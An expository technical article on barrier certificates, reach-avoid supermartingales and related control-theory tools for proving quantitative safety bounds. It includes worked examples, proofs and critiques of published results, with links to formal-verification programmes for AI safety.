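# Barrier certificates, reach-avoid supermartingales and contraction metrics as proofs of quantitative safety bounds

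## What a certificate claims about a controlled system

In control theory, a certificate is a function whose properties, once checked, imply that a system will behave in a certain way. Engineers look for certificates when a controller acts continually on a physical system, such as a robot, an aircraft or a power grid, and one bad run could do serious damage. A barrier certificate puts an upper limit on the chance that the system enters a forbidden region. A reach-avoid supermartingale puts a lower limit on the chance that the system reaches a target without entering the forbidden region first. A contraction metric limits how far the system strays from a planned path. Each certificate is checked at individual states, and a theorem extends the result to whole trajectories, so there is no need to compute them.

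### The closed loop and its sets

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with whatever acts on the system from now on, determines what happens next. For a simple vehicle these might be position and velocity. A policy π is the rule that maps the state to a control action, and in recent work it is often a neural network. The system together with the controller that acts on it forms the closed loop, which the mathematics treats as one dynamical system. In discrete time the closed loop is

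x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t)),

where f describes the dynamics and w(t) is the disturbance at step t, such as a gust of wind or an error in a sensor. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, the paper that introduced reach-avoid supermartingales, use this form. In continuous time a differential equation, ẋ(t) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t)), replaces the step-by-step rule.

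A certificate for a closed loop holds for one policy only, because the policy is part of the equation. If a developer retrains the network, somebody has to repeat the check. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model proposes certificates, tests every candidate against a specific policy. A control barrier function instead certifies that some controller exists that would make the system safe, according to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026). Anyone judging a certificate should find out early which of the two it establishes, since the existence of a safe action at every state does not show that the network in use will choose it.

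The claim also depends on what the designer knows about the disturbance w. If the designer knows only that w stays within certain limits, the claim is that the system never enters the region under any sequence of disturbances within those limits. If the designer knows or assumes a probability distribution for w, the conclusion is a probability. Using only limits requires less knowledge but tends to give pessimistic answers, while using a distribution gives a sharper number that depends on the distribution being right.

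The initial set contains the states where the system may start, the unsafe set those where it must never be, and the target set those where it should arrive. The horizon is the length of time for which the bound holds, finite or infinite. *BarrierBench* (2025), a benchmark of safety problems for language models, uses an infinite one: a system is safe if every trajectory from the initial set stays out of the unsafe set for all time. With random disturbances that is often too much to ask, and a system with a single state variable is enough to show why:

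x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + w(t).

Here w(t) is a Gaussian disturbance with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, drawn independently at each step. The initial set is |x| ≤ 0.5, the unsafe set is |x| ≥ 1, the target set is |x| ≤ 0.3, and the horizon is 20 steps. For example, x could be a vehicle's sideways distance from the centre of its lane. The policy u = −0.2x, which steers back by a fifth of that distance at each step, turns the open system x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t) into this closed loop.

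A Gaussian disturbance has no upper limit, so no proof can show that the system never enters the unsafe set. From x = 0.5, a single disturbance of 0.6, which is six standard deviations, carries the system there, and the probability of one at least that large is about one in a billion. Over an infinite horizon, the system enters the unsafe set with probability 1, because every step carries at least some fixed positive chance of a jump into it. A useful safety claim about this system therefore needs either a finite horizon, here the 20 steps, or an event, such as arrival at the target, after which the claim no longer applies.

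### What simulation leaves open

An alternative to a certificate is to simulate the closed loop many times and count the failures. If 3,000 runs of the example, all from x(0) = 0.5, stay out of the unsafe set, then the failure probability from that starting point is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A certificate's claim, however, covers every starting point in the initial set. In one dimension, a tester could try a fine grid of starting points and argue that the points in between behave similarly. With ten state variables, a grid of only ten values per variable has ten billion points, and the argument about the points in between needs its own proof.

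*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper on AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, discusses a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. It concludes that the car's failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. The word "probably" matters because a car that fails once per million miles on average still completes a million miles without a failure about 37% of the time. The paper adds that the conditions may change, for instance if human drivers become more aggressive around cars they have grown used to.

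Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, makes a similar objection to evaluating AI models before release. An evaluator samples a model's answers to a finite set of questions. Finding a problem tells the evaluator something definite, but finding none gives little reason for confidence about prompts outside the set. Dalrymple would prefer a probabilistic guarantee that holds for every member of an infinite family of starting conditions. A certificate has this form, since its inequalities hold for all states in a region.

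Simulation still has some advantages. It works with any simulator, including one that nobody can write down as a formula, and its estimate for a given starting point is often much closer to the true probability than a certificate's bound. It also finds bad candidates with little computation. Cao and colleagues' method checks every proposed certificate at sampled states before any proof begins and rejects the candidate if a sample violates a condition. A candidate that passes still needs a proof that covers the whole region.

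### Finding a certificate and checking it

The general idea of a certificate comes from computer science. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that return, with each answer, a witness that lets the user verify that this particular answer is right. The first example takes a graph, which is a set of points with lines between some of them, and asks whether the points can be coloured with two colours so that every line joins points of different colours. An ordinary program answers yes or no, and the user has to trust it. A certifying program that answers yes also returns the colouring, which the user can check line by line. If the answer is no, the program returns a cycle with an odd number of lines. Such a cycle can't be coloured with two colours, because the colours would have to alternate and an odd number of steps leads back to the first point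 with the wrong colour.

The user only has to understand why an odd cycle proves the answer correct, and does not need to know how the program found the witness or even that a witness always exists. The program may be arbitrarily complicated and may contain bugs, because the check will fail if a bug spoils the answer or the witness. This makes the idea attractive for neural networks and language models, which are good at producing candidates but hard to trust.

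Cao and colleagues give an example from control. A system with two state variables starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 centred on the point (2, 2). The language model proposed a policy and the function W(x) = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside the unit circle, zero on it and negative outside. The initial set lies inside the circle and the unsafe disc lies outside, so the system is safe if no trajectory can leave the circle. None can if W increases with time wherever W = 0, because every trajectory at the circle is then heading inwards. The proof shows that W grows at a rate of at least 3/10 at every point of the circle. This establishes safety for all time and for every starting point in the initial set, without solving the differential equation.

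Checking a certificate is easier than finding one, but for nonlinear systems it can still take substantial work. Dalrymple and colleagues liken finding a proof to looking for a needle in a haystack, and checking it to confirming that the object in hand is a needle. They note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking, but that figure applies to a complete formal proof. A function such as W is only a candidate until someone proves its inequalities, which have to hold at infinitely many states, whereas a graph has finitely many lines. Cao and colleagues first gave the inequality on the circle to a solver, a program that searches for a violation or establishes that there is none, and it ran into its 30-second limit. A language model then wrote a proof in Lean, a language whose small core program checks each step, and succeeded on the third attempt. Their method produced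 verified certificates for 81 of 105 benchmark problems. Solvers alone left 22 of those 81 certificates unresolved.

The comparison with graphs also fails because a certifying program for two-colouring produces a witness for either answer, whereas a failed search for a barrier certificate produces none. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that barrier conditions are generally sufficient for safety but not necessary, so a failed search does not show whether the system is safe.

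### Supermartingales and the maximal inequality

The unit circle in the last example is a barrier because W is certain to rise wherever W = 0. Classical stability proofs use a similar idea: a Lyapunov function decreases along every trajectory, so a trajectory that starts where the function is below some level stays below that level. Random disturbances generally rule this out, as Žikelić and colleagues explain, because an unlucky disturbance can push the function up. A designer can still require the function to decrease on average, which makes its value along a trajectory a supermartingale.

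A supermartingale is a sequence of random quantities X₀, X₁, X₂, … whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never above the present value:

E[X(t+1) | X₀, …, X(t)] ≤ X(t).

A gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game is the standard example. If the sequence is also nonnegative, then for every level λ > 0

P(sup X ≥ λ) ≤ E[X₀]/λ,

where sup X is the least upper bound of the sequence over all time. This is the maximal inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939. Most of the probability bounds for barrier certificates and reach-avoid supermartingales come from it or from a close variant, and the proof is short. Žikelić and colleagues give a version in their appendix.

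Let T be the first time at which X reaches λ or more, with T infinite if that never happens. Now freeze the process at time T, so that it keeps the value X(T) for ever after. The frozen process is still a supermartingale, because it moves like X before T and does not move afterwards. Its expected value at any time n is therefore at most E[X₀]. At time n the frozen process is at least λ if T ≤ n, and it is at least zero otherwise. Its expected value is thus at least λ · P(T ≤ n), which gives

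λ · P(T ≤ n) ≤ E[X₀].

After we divide by λ and let n tend to infinity, the left side becomes the probability that X ever reaches λ. The supremum could equal λ without X ever reaching it, but applying the result to levels just below λ covers that case.

For a process that starts at 20, the numbers are:

- Chance of ever reaching 100: at most 20/100 = 0.2.
- Chance of ever reaching 1,000: at most 20/1,000 = 0.02.

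The bound can be exact. A gambler who starts with £20 and makes fair £1 bets until the money runs out or reaches £100 ends up with £100 with probability exactly 0.2. The bound is also much stronger than a separate bound for each moment. Markov's inequality, the elementary result for a single nonnegative random quantity, gives the same 0.2 for the event that the process is at 100 or above at one fixed time. Adding up these bounds over twenty steps would give 4, which is useless as a bound on a probability. The maximal inequality gives 0.2 for all times together.

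Let V be a nonnegative function on the states of a closed-loop system such that, from every state x, the expected value of V after one step is at most V(x). Then V(x(0)), V(x(1)), … is a supermartingale. If V is at most 1 on the initial set and at least 50 on the unsafe set, the probability that the system ever enters the unsafe set is at most 1/50 from any initial state. Because the condition involves only one step at a time, a checker can verify it over states without examining trajectories.

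For the system x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + w(t), no such V can give a useful bound, because the system eventually enters the unsafe set with probability 1 and no valid upper bound on that probability can be lower. The condition must therefore be weakened. A barrier certificate can let V rise slowly in expectation, but the bound then holds only over a finite horizon. A reach-avoid supermartingale requires V to fall only until the system reaches the target.

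### Where the grouping comes from

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) sets out a programme to prove quantitative safety bounds for AI systems that act in the physical world. ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British public funder. The thesis credits McConnell and colleagues with the concept of a certificate and lists eight kinds that could help, including barrier certificates, reach-avoid supermartingales and contraction metrics. The other five are Alethe and LFSC (two formats in which solvers record their reasoning), proofs by Noetherian induction, records of a branch-and-bound search, and certificates that rest on abstract interpretation or on the propagation of bounds. Dalrymple's revised edition from the same year keeps all eight.

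The thesis also gives the general form of the claims that it wants to prove. For every value of a parameter θ in some set Θ,

P( B(x(t₁(θ)), θ) | A(x(t₀(θ)), θ) ) ∈ [l(θ), u(θ)].

The claim is that if condition A holds for the state at time t₀, then the probability that condition B holds at time t₁ lies between l and u. In the one-dimensional example, θ can be the starting point, A the condition that x(0) = θ, and B the condition that the system has visited the unsafe set by step 20. Since B refers to the state at a single time, the state needs an extra entry that records whether the system has visited the unsafe set. A barrier certificate then gives the upper bound u. A reach-avoid supermartingale gives the lower bound l when B is instead the condition that the system has reached the target without first visiting the unsafe set. A contraction metric also gives l when B is the condition that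 the system is inside a tube, a region around the planned trajectory.

Dalrymple and colleagues place certificates within a wider scheme they call guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, so the guarantee's value depends on how accurate that model is. In the running example, the equation and its Gaussian noise are the world model, a limit on the probability of reaching |x| ≥ 1 within 20 steps is the specification, and the program that checks the certificate's inequalities is the verifier. On their scale for verifiers, which runs from level 0 to level 10, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure is at level 9, above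 every form of testing.

The grouping is for convenience, and ARIA has since changed the list. *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme thesis (Ammann, May 2026), lists barrier functions among classical certificates and reach-avoid supermartingales among neural ones, but omits contraction metrics. It gives no reason and presents the certificates only as examples, so the omission is weak evidence of a judgement against contraction metrics. The split between classical and neural is also loose. Žikelić and colleagues trained their supermartingales as neural networks, but their definition requires only a continuous function.

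Control theorists usually group barrier functions and contraction metrics with Lyapunov functions. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* does this, and refers readers to a 2023 survey by Charles Dawson, Sicun Gao and Chuchu Fan that covers the same three. ARIA's list has reach-avoid supermartingales instead of Lyapunov functions. The two are closely related, since Žikelić and colleagues present the reach-avoid supermartingale as a stochastic extension of the level sets of a Lyapunov function.

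## Bounding the chance of entering a forbidden region with a barrier certificate

A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that is low on the initial set and high on the unsafe set. The dynamics cannot raise B, or can raise it only slowly in expectation. In *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004) proposed using such functions to prove safety without computing the set of states a system can reach.

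### Disturbances with a known limit

For a closed loop in continuous time, ẋ = f(x, w), whose disturbance w stays within a known limit, a differentiable function B is a barrier certificate if

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state,
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state,
- (∂B/∂x) f(x, w) ≤ 0 for every state x and every disturbance w within the limit.

The left side of the last inequality is the rate at which B changes along a trajectory. If a trajectory went from the initial set to the unsafe set, B would go from zero or below to a positive value. It would have to increase at some point along the way, which the inequality forbids. The barrier is the set where B = 0, and no trajectory that starts in the initial set can cross it.

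Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, gives the example of the two-variable system ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂. The system starts in a disc of radius 0.5 around (1.5, 0) and must stay out of a disc of radius 0.4 around (−1, −1). The initial disc contains an unstable equilibrium at (√3, 0). Trajectories that start close to it can stay nearby arbitrarily long before leaving, so no finite-time computation covers them all. A polynomial barrier certificate B of degree four proves that no trajectory from the initial disc ever enters the forbidden one.

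Prajna also proved a converse, that under reasonable technical conditions a safe nonlinear continuous system has a barrier certificate. The theorem does not provide the function, which may be too complicated for any search program to handle.

### Checking the derivative only at the barrier

Requiring B not to increase anywhere is stricter than necessary, because only its behaviour near the barrier matters. Relaxing the condition elsewhere can let the proof cover much larger disturbances. One of Prajna's examples has three state variables and a controller that switches on when x₁ grows and off again when the state is near the origin. The certificate has one function for each mode, and a switch may not take the state from B ≤ 0 to B > 0. The goal was to prove that |x₁| never exceeds 5. With degree-four polynomials and the condition imposed everywhere, the proof covered only disturbances up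 to 0.005. Relaxing the condition away from the barrier, in two further rounds of search, extended it to disturbances up to 1.

Prajna and Jadbabaie's first theorem is false as stated, because its relaxed condition requires (∂B/∂x) f ≤ 0 only at states where B = 0. A counterexample is the system ẋ = 1 with initial set x ≤ −1, unsafe set x ≥ 1, and B(x) = x³. B is negative on the initial set and positive on the unsafe set. It is zero only at x = 0, where its derivative 3x² is also zero, so the condition holds whichever way the system moves. But this system moves right, from the initial set into the unsafe set.

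This counterexample comes from Prajna's thesis, which gives two ways to repair the theorem. One is to require a strict inequality, so that B is falling wherever B = 0. Cao and colleagues' unit-circle certificate satisfies this condition. The other keeps the inequality non-strict but requires that ∂B/∂x is not zero at the barrier and that f is locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any state there is a limit on how fast f changes with x. Without the Lipschitz condition, a differential equation can have several solutions from the same starting point. For example, ẋ = x^(1/3) has one solution that stays at x = 0 and another, x(t) = (2t/3)^(3/2), that starts there and moves away. If B(x) = x and the unsafe set is x ≥ 1, the time derivative of B is zero at the barrier, but the second solution still reaches the unsafe set.

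A third condition avoids both problems. *Permissive Barrier Certificates for Safe Stabilization Using Sum-of-squares* (2018) describes certificates that may move towards the barrier while the state is inside the safe region. In the notation used here, the usual form of the condition is

(∂B/∂x) f(x, w) ≤ −κ B(x) for all x and w,

with a constant κ > 0. Inside the safe region B is negative, so the right side is positive and B may rise, but less and less quickly as it nears zero. The condition implies that e^(κt) B(x(t)) never increases, so a trajectory that starts with B ≤ 0 keeps B ≤ 0.

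The example x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + w(t) shows why a designer would want this freedom. Replace the Gaussian disturbance by one that satisfies |w| ≤ 0.1, and let B(x) = |x| − 0.5. After one step

B(x(t+1)) ≤ 0.8|x(t)| + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.8 B(x(t)).

This is the discrete-time counterpart of the permissive condition. If B is at most zero now, it is at most zero at the next step, so the system never leaves |x| ≤ 0.5 and never reaches the unsafe set |x| ≥ 1. The same calculation with a disturbance limit of d shows that the system never leaves |x| ≤ 5d, so it is safe for any d below 0.2.

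No polynomial could prove this under the stricter rule that B must never rise. Disturbances of at most 0.1 can steer the system from any state strictly between −0.5 and 0.5 to any other. A function that never rises would therefore have the same value at all of these states, and a polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere. Checking only the states where B = 0 is also not enough in discrete time, because a single step can cross the barrier without landing on it.

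### Control barrier functions and the safety filter

So far the policy has been fixed. A control barrier function leaves the policy open and requires that a safe action exist at each state. Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer wrote about such functions in 2007, and Aaron Ames and co-authors later combined them with an optimisation that runs while the system operates. Applications include adaptive cruise control and two-legged walking robots.

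The method suits systems of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, in which the action u enters linearly. By custom the function, h, has the opposite sign to B, so that h ≥ 0 is the region in which the system must stay. It is a control barrier function if every state in this region has an admissible action u with

(∂h/∂x) f(x) + (∂h/∂x) g(x) u ≥ −κ h(x).

At a given state everything in this inequality except u is a known number, so it is a single linear constraint on the action. A safety filter takes the action u₀ that a policy proposes and solves

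minimise |u − u₀|² subject to the inequality above and to the limits on u.

This is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly enough to repeat at every control step. The filter applies u₀ if it satisfies the constraint, and otherwise applies the nearest action that does.

For example, let a car travel at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance s, and let u be its acceleration. Its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s², so it needs v²/10 metres to stop, and h = s − v²/10 is the distance to spare. Along a trajectory h changes at the rate −v − vu/5. With v = 20 m/s and κ = 0.5 per second, the filter works as follows when the policy proposes to coast (u = 0):

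| Distance s | Distance to spare h | Constraint on u | Filter's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | u ≤ 2.5 m/s² | 0 (unchanged) |
| 60 m | 20 m | u ≤ −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | u ≤ −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

Suppose now that the road is wet and the brakes can deliver only 4 m/s². At 40 metres the constraint still requires 5 m/s², so no admissible action satisfies it and the quadratic program has no solution. The designer has to rule this out in advance by showing that every state in the region h ≥ 0 has an action that satisfies both the constraint and the actuator limits. Some implementations let the program violate the constraint at a penalty so that it always returns an action, but the guarantee lapses whenever the constraint is violated.

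A safety filter enforces the inequality whatever the policy proposes, so unlike a certificate for one fixed policy, it stays valid when a developer retrains the network. The proof depends on the filter, the equations for f and g, and the actuator limits, so the policy network doesn't need to be verified.

### Random disturbances

With Gaussian noise no barrier is certain to hold, so Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2007), in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, use B to bound a probability. In discrete time, and with an allowance for slow growth, the conditions are

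- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state,
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state,
- B(x) ≤ α for every initial state,
- E[B(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] ≤ B(x) + β for every safe state x,

with constants α ≥ 0 and β ≥ 0. They imply that from any initial state

P(the system enters the unsafe set within H steps) ≤ α + βH.

To prove this, let Y(t) = B(x(t)) + β(H − t), and freeze Y once the system enters the unsafe set. At each step before that, the expected value of B rises by at most β while the other term falls by β, so Y is a supermartingale. It is nonnegative up to step H, starts at or below α + βH, and is at least 1 when the system enters the unsafe set. The maximal inequality with level 1 gives the bound.

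If β = 0, the bound is α for every horizon, so the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most α. This is the form in the 2007 paper. In *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019), Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan point out that requiring β = 0 is often too restrictive, since no suitable supermartingale exists on a bounded set where the noise does not vanish. They credit Jacob Steinhardt and Russ Tedrake (2012) with the relaxation that allows a constant β.

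β = 0 is possible in a variant of the running example where the disturbance multiplies the state, x(t+1) = (0.8 + w(t)) x(t), because the noise then shrinks to zero as x does. Here E[x(t+1)²] = (0.64 + 0.01) x(t)², which is at most x(t)². With B = x² and |x(0)| ≤ 0.5, the chance of ever reaching |x| ≥ 1 is at most 0.25. With B = x⁴, the expected value of B is multiplied by 0.4483 at each step, and the bound is 0.0625.

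### Three certificates for the running example

In the original example, the disturbance is added to the state, and β must be positive. The initial set is |x| ≤ 0.5, the unsafe set is |x| ≥ 1, the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and the horizon is 20 steps.

Take B(x) = x² first. Its largest value on the initial set is α = 0.25. Since w has mean zero and variance 0.01,

E[(0.8x + w)²] = 0.64x² + 0.01,

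which exceeds x² by 0.01 − 0.36x². The excess is greatest at x = 0, so β = 0.01. The bound is 0.25 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.45.

For B(x) = x⁴, α = 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. The fourth moment of w is 3 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0003, and the odd moments vanish, so

E[(0.8x + w)⁴] = 0.4096x⁴ + 0.0384x² + 0.0003.

This exceeds x⁴ by −0.5904x⁴ + 0.0384x² + 0.0003, which has a maximum of about 0.000924 at x² ≈ 0.0325. The bound is 0.0625 + 20 × 0.000924 ≈ 0.081.

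The hyperbolic cosine, cosh(z) = (e^z + e^(−z))/2, rises much more steeply. Let B(x) = cosh(20x)/cosh(20), which is 1 at |x| = 1. On the initial set it is at most cosh(10)/cosh(20) ≈ 0.0000454. For Gaussian noise E[e^(20w)] = e^((20 × 0.1)²/2) = e², and therefore

E[cosh(20(0.8x + w))] = e² cosh(16x).

The difference e² cosh(16x) − cosh(20x) reaches its maximum of about 902 near |x| = 0.44. Dividing this maximum by cosh(20) ≈ 243 million gives β ≈ 3.72 × 10⁻⁶.

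| B(x) | α | β | α + 20β |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| x⁴ | 0.0625 | 0.000924 | 0.081 |
| cosh(20x)/cosh(20) | 0.0000454 | 0.00000372 | 0.00012 |

All three bounds are correct for the same system, although the largest is almost 4,000 times the smallest, so we can infer little from a bound of 0.45 about how dangerous the system is. The bound from x² reaches 1 after 75 steps and becomes uninformative, while the bound from the hyperbolic cosine stays below 1 for more than 260,000 steps. But the hyperbolic cosine bound depends on the noise being Gaussian far into the tails, whereas the x² bound uses only the noise's mean and variance.

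The true probability for this system can be estimated by hand. From x(0) = 0.5, the state after t steps is Gaussian with mean 0.5 × 0.8ᵗ and variance 0.01(1 − 0.64ᵗ)/0.36. The chance of being in the unsafe set is highest at the third step, at about 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, and the chances for all twenty steps add up to about 4.0 × 10⁻⁷. The failure probability lies between these two numbers, so even the best bound in the table is at least 300 times too high. Adjusting the steepness helps little. With 22 in place of 20, the bound is still about 0.0001.

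### Growth that depends on the state

The condition with a constant β makes the same allowance at every state. For B = x² this is wasteful, because the expected value rises only when x is near zero. Near the edge of the safe set it falls sharply. Santoyo and colleagues use a condition that records this. In discrete time it is

E[B(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] ≤ r B(x) + β,

where r is a constant factor. Their first paper treats continuous time, and a later one, *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (Santoyo, 2019), covers both.

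Applying the inequality H times suggests the bound

r^H α + β(1 + r + … + r^(H−1)).

For B = x² the inequality holds with r = 0.64 and β = 0.01, and the formula gives 0.028. But this number bounds only the chance of being in the unsafe set at step 20. It would miss a trajectory that entered the set at step 5 and came back. The formula covers the whole horizon if r + β ≥ 1, because it then stays at or above 1 on the unsafe set however many steps remain. With β = 0.01 the smallest permitted factor is r = 0.99, and the formula becomes

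1 − (1 − α)(1 − β)^H = 1 − 0.75 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.387.

This improves on the bound of 0.45 using the same function and assumptions. For x⁴ the bound drops only from 0.081 to 0.080, and for the hyperbolic cosine the change is too small to see because α and β are already very small.

The gain is larger when the noise is strong. Santoyo and colleagues tested the continuous-time system dx = −x dt + σ dw over one second, with the unsafe set |x| ≥ 1, and used 5,000 simulated runs as a reference. At high noise levels, an earlier method with a constant β gave bounds of 1 or more, while degree-16 polynomials under the new condition gave bounds below 1. They also searched for controllers and certificates together. For a nonlinear system with two state variables, the bound without control was between 0.86 and 0.95, depending on the noise, and the polynomial controllers they found lowered it to the goal of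 0.10.

*On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) relaxes the requirement r + β ≥ 1 by showing that it is enough for the formula, with B(x) in place of α, to be at least 1 on the unsafe set when all H steps remain. The formula is monotone in the number of remaining steps, so if it is at least 1 at both ends of the range, it is at least 1 in between. This version also allows any positive r, including values above 1, which earlier conditions treated separately.

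One of the two test systems is x(t+1) = (−0.5 + w(t)) x(t), with w(t) uniform between −1 and 1. The state starts at −0.9 and must stay between −1 and 1 for 50 steps. For r = 1/1.01, the new condition gave a failure bound of 0.592 and the old one gave 0.743, while the exact probability is 0.232. When each method used the best r from the tested range, the bounds were almost the same (0.589 for the new condition and 0.590 for the old). The new condition therefore mainly protects against a bad choice of r.

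Their other system, x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t), is close to the running example. It has the same Gaussian noise, unsafe set and horizon, but it starts within 0.1 of zero and has no pull towards the centre. With r = 1 the bound is 0.21, the same as B = x² gives by hand (0.01 + 20 × 0.01). With r = 1/0.96 it is 0.19. The reflection principle for Brownian motion puts the true probability below 0.06, although Chen and colleagues suggest that existing bounds are already quite tight here.

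### The exact failure probability as a certificate

Chen and colleagues reach their condition through dynamic programming, which computes a quantity for k remaining steps from the same quantity for k − 1. Let V_k(x) be the exact probability that the system, now at x, is in the unsafe set now or enters it within k steps. On the unsafe set V_k = 1 for every k. On the safe set V₀ = 0, and

V_k(x) = E[V_(k−1)(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x].

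Every barrier certificate with constants α and β satisfies V_k ≤ B + kβ, by induction. For k = 0 the claim is that B is at least 1 on the unsafe set and at least 0 elsewhere. If it holds for k − 1, then at a safe state

V_k(x) ≤ E[B(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] + (k−1)β ≤ B(x) + kβ,

and at an unsafe state V_k = 1 ≤ B. Setting k = H gives the bound α + βH again, this time without the maximal inequality.

On this reading, a certificate is a simple function that lies above the exact failure probability, ideally only slightly. If the certificate may change with the number of steps left, k, we can use the exact failure probabilities V_k as the certificate. They satisfy the expectation condition with equality and no allowance for growth. The resulting bound is the largest value of V_H on the initial set, which is the true worst-case probability, so no valid certificate can give a lower bound. However,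 computing V_k requires its values over the whole state space at every step, which is infeasible in high dimensions. A simpler certificate is less accurate, but a program can write it down and check it.

The running example has a certificate that comes close to V_k and still has a formula. Let N_k(x) be the expected number of visits to the unsafe set from now until k steps later:

N_k(x) = P(|x(0)| ≥ 1) + P(|x(1)| ≥ 1) + … + P(|x(k)| ≥ 1), with x(0) = x.

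N_k is at least 1 on the unsafe set, because the count of visits includes the present moment. From a safe state x, the expected value of N_(k−1) after one step is exactly N_k(x), so the bound needs no allowance for growth. The bound is N₂₀(0.5) = 4.0 × 10⁻⁷, the sum computed above. Using N₂₀ at every step still gives a bound of about 4.4 × 10⁻⁷, since its expected value rises by at most 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ per step. The bounds in the table are therefore weak because of the functions chosen, not because of the α + βH theorem. N_k has a formula here only because the system is linear and the noise is Gaussian.

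### Moving obstacles

Certificates that change with time are also useful when the unsafe set moves, as it does for a robot among other vehicles. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, compare two approaches. One adds the obstacle's position to the state, which makes the unsafe set stationary in a larger space and allows the ordinary theorem to apply. Its cost grows quickly with the number of obstacles. The other uses a separate function B(x, i) for each number i of steps left, with the conditions

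- B(x, i) ≥ 0 everywhere, and B(x, i) ≥ 1 on the set that is unsafe when i steps are left,
- B(x, H) ≤ α on the initial set,
- E[B(x(t+1), i−1) | x(t) = x] ≤ B(x, i) + βᵢ on the safe set.

The failure probability is then at most α + β₁ + … + β_H, by the same induction as before. Because i counts down, an implementation must use the obstacle's position at time H − i, whereas the paper's conditions use its position at time i.

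In their experiments, the changing certificates gave much better bounds than the approach with the enlarged state. For a Van der Pol oscillator (a standard nonlinear test system) with one moving obstacle and ten steps, they report a lower bound of 0.81 on the probability of staying safe, which took 28 seconds to compute. The approach with the enlarged state gave a lower bound of 0.22 and took 900 seconds.

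Neither figure can describe the system as the paper defines it. The initial set is the square in which both variables lie between −5 and 5, and the state space extends to ±7. From the corner (5, 5), the printed equations take the second variable to 5 + 0.1 × (−5 − 24 × 5) = −7.5 in one step, with noise of standard deviation 0.02. If leaving the state space counts as unsafe, the system fails almost surely from that corner, and the correct worst-case safety bound is close to zero. Either the printed set-up contains an error or the computed certificates are invalid. The theorem does not depend on the experiment, but the size of the improvement remains unsettled until somebody repeats the experiment.

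### Bounds from the other side

If a barrier certificate shows only that the failure probability is at most 0.45, the system may be dangerous or the bound may be loose. A lower bound on the failure probability can help to determine which. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) obtains a lower bound by reversing the inequalities of Chen and colleagues. The function v must be at most 1 on the unsafe set and at most 0 elsewhere, and on the safe set its expected next value must be at least r v(x) + β. If the expression r^H v(x) + β(1 + r + … + r^(H−1)) is also at most 1 on the unsafe set, its value at the starting point is a lower bound on the probability of failure.

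An earlier condition of this kind required v to be bounded. On an unbounded state space, this requirement excludes every polynomial except the constants, and search programs work best with polynomials. The refined condition drops the requirement.

Xue and colleagues give upper bounds on the probability of staying safe. In one example, a random walk starts at −0.9, moves by a uniform random amount between −1 and 1 at each step, and must stay at or below zero for ten steps. A polynomial of degree 14 gave an upper bound of 0.514 on the probability of success, and simulation gave 0.479. Polynomials of degree six or less gave bounds above 0.96, which are almost useless. In a population model with two variables and 50 steps, the refined condition gave a bound of 0.820, close to the simulated 0.814, while the earlier condition gave 0.945 with polynomials of the same degree.

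The population model becomes unsafe with probability at least 0.18. An engineer who needs a failure probability below 0.1 therefore has to change the system, because a better barrier certificate won't help.

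## Proving that the system reaches its target first with a reach-avoid supermartingale

A barrier certificate can exist for a controller that keeps a car parked, because the certificate does not require the system to reach a target. The reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM) of Žikelić and colleagues gives a lower bound p on the probability that the system reaches the target before the unsafe set. The bound has no deadline, so a run counts as a success however long it takes to arrive.

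### The four conditions

A RASM for the probability p is a continuous function V on the states such that

- V(x) ≥ 0 for every state,
- V(x) ≤ 1 for every initial state,
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1−p) for every unsafe state,
- for some constant ε > 0, E[V(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] ≤ V(x) − ε for every state x outside the target with V(x) ≤ 1/(1−p).

For p = 0.9, the level 1/(1−p) is 10. The system starts where V is at most 1, V tends to fall, and a run can become unsafe only if V reaches at least 10.

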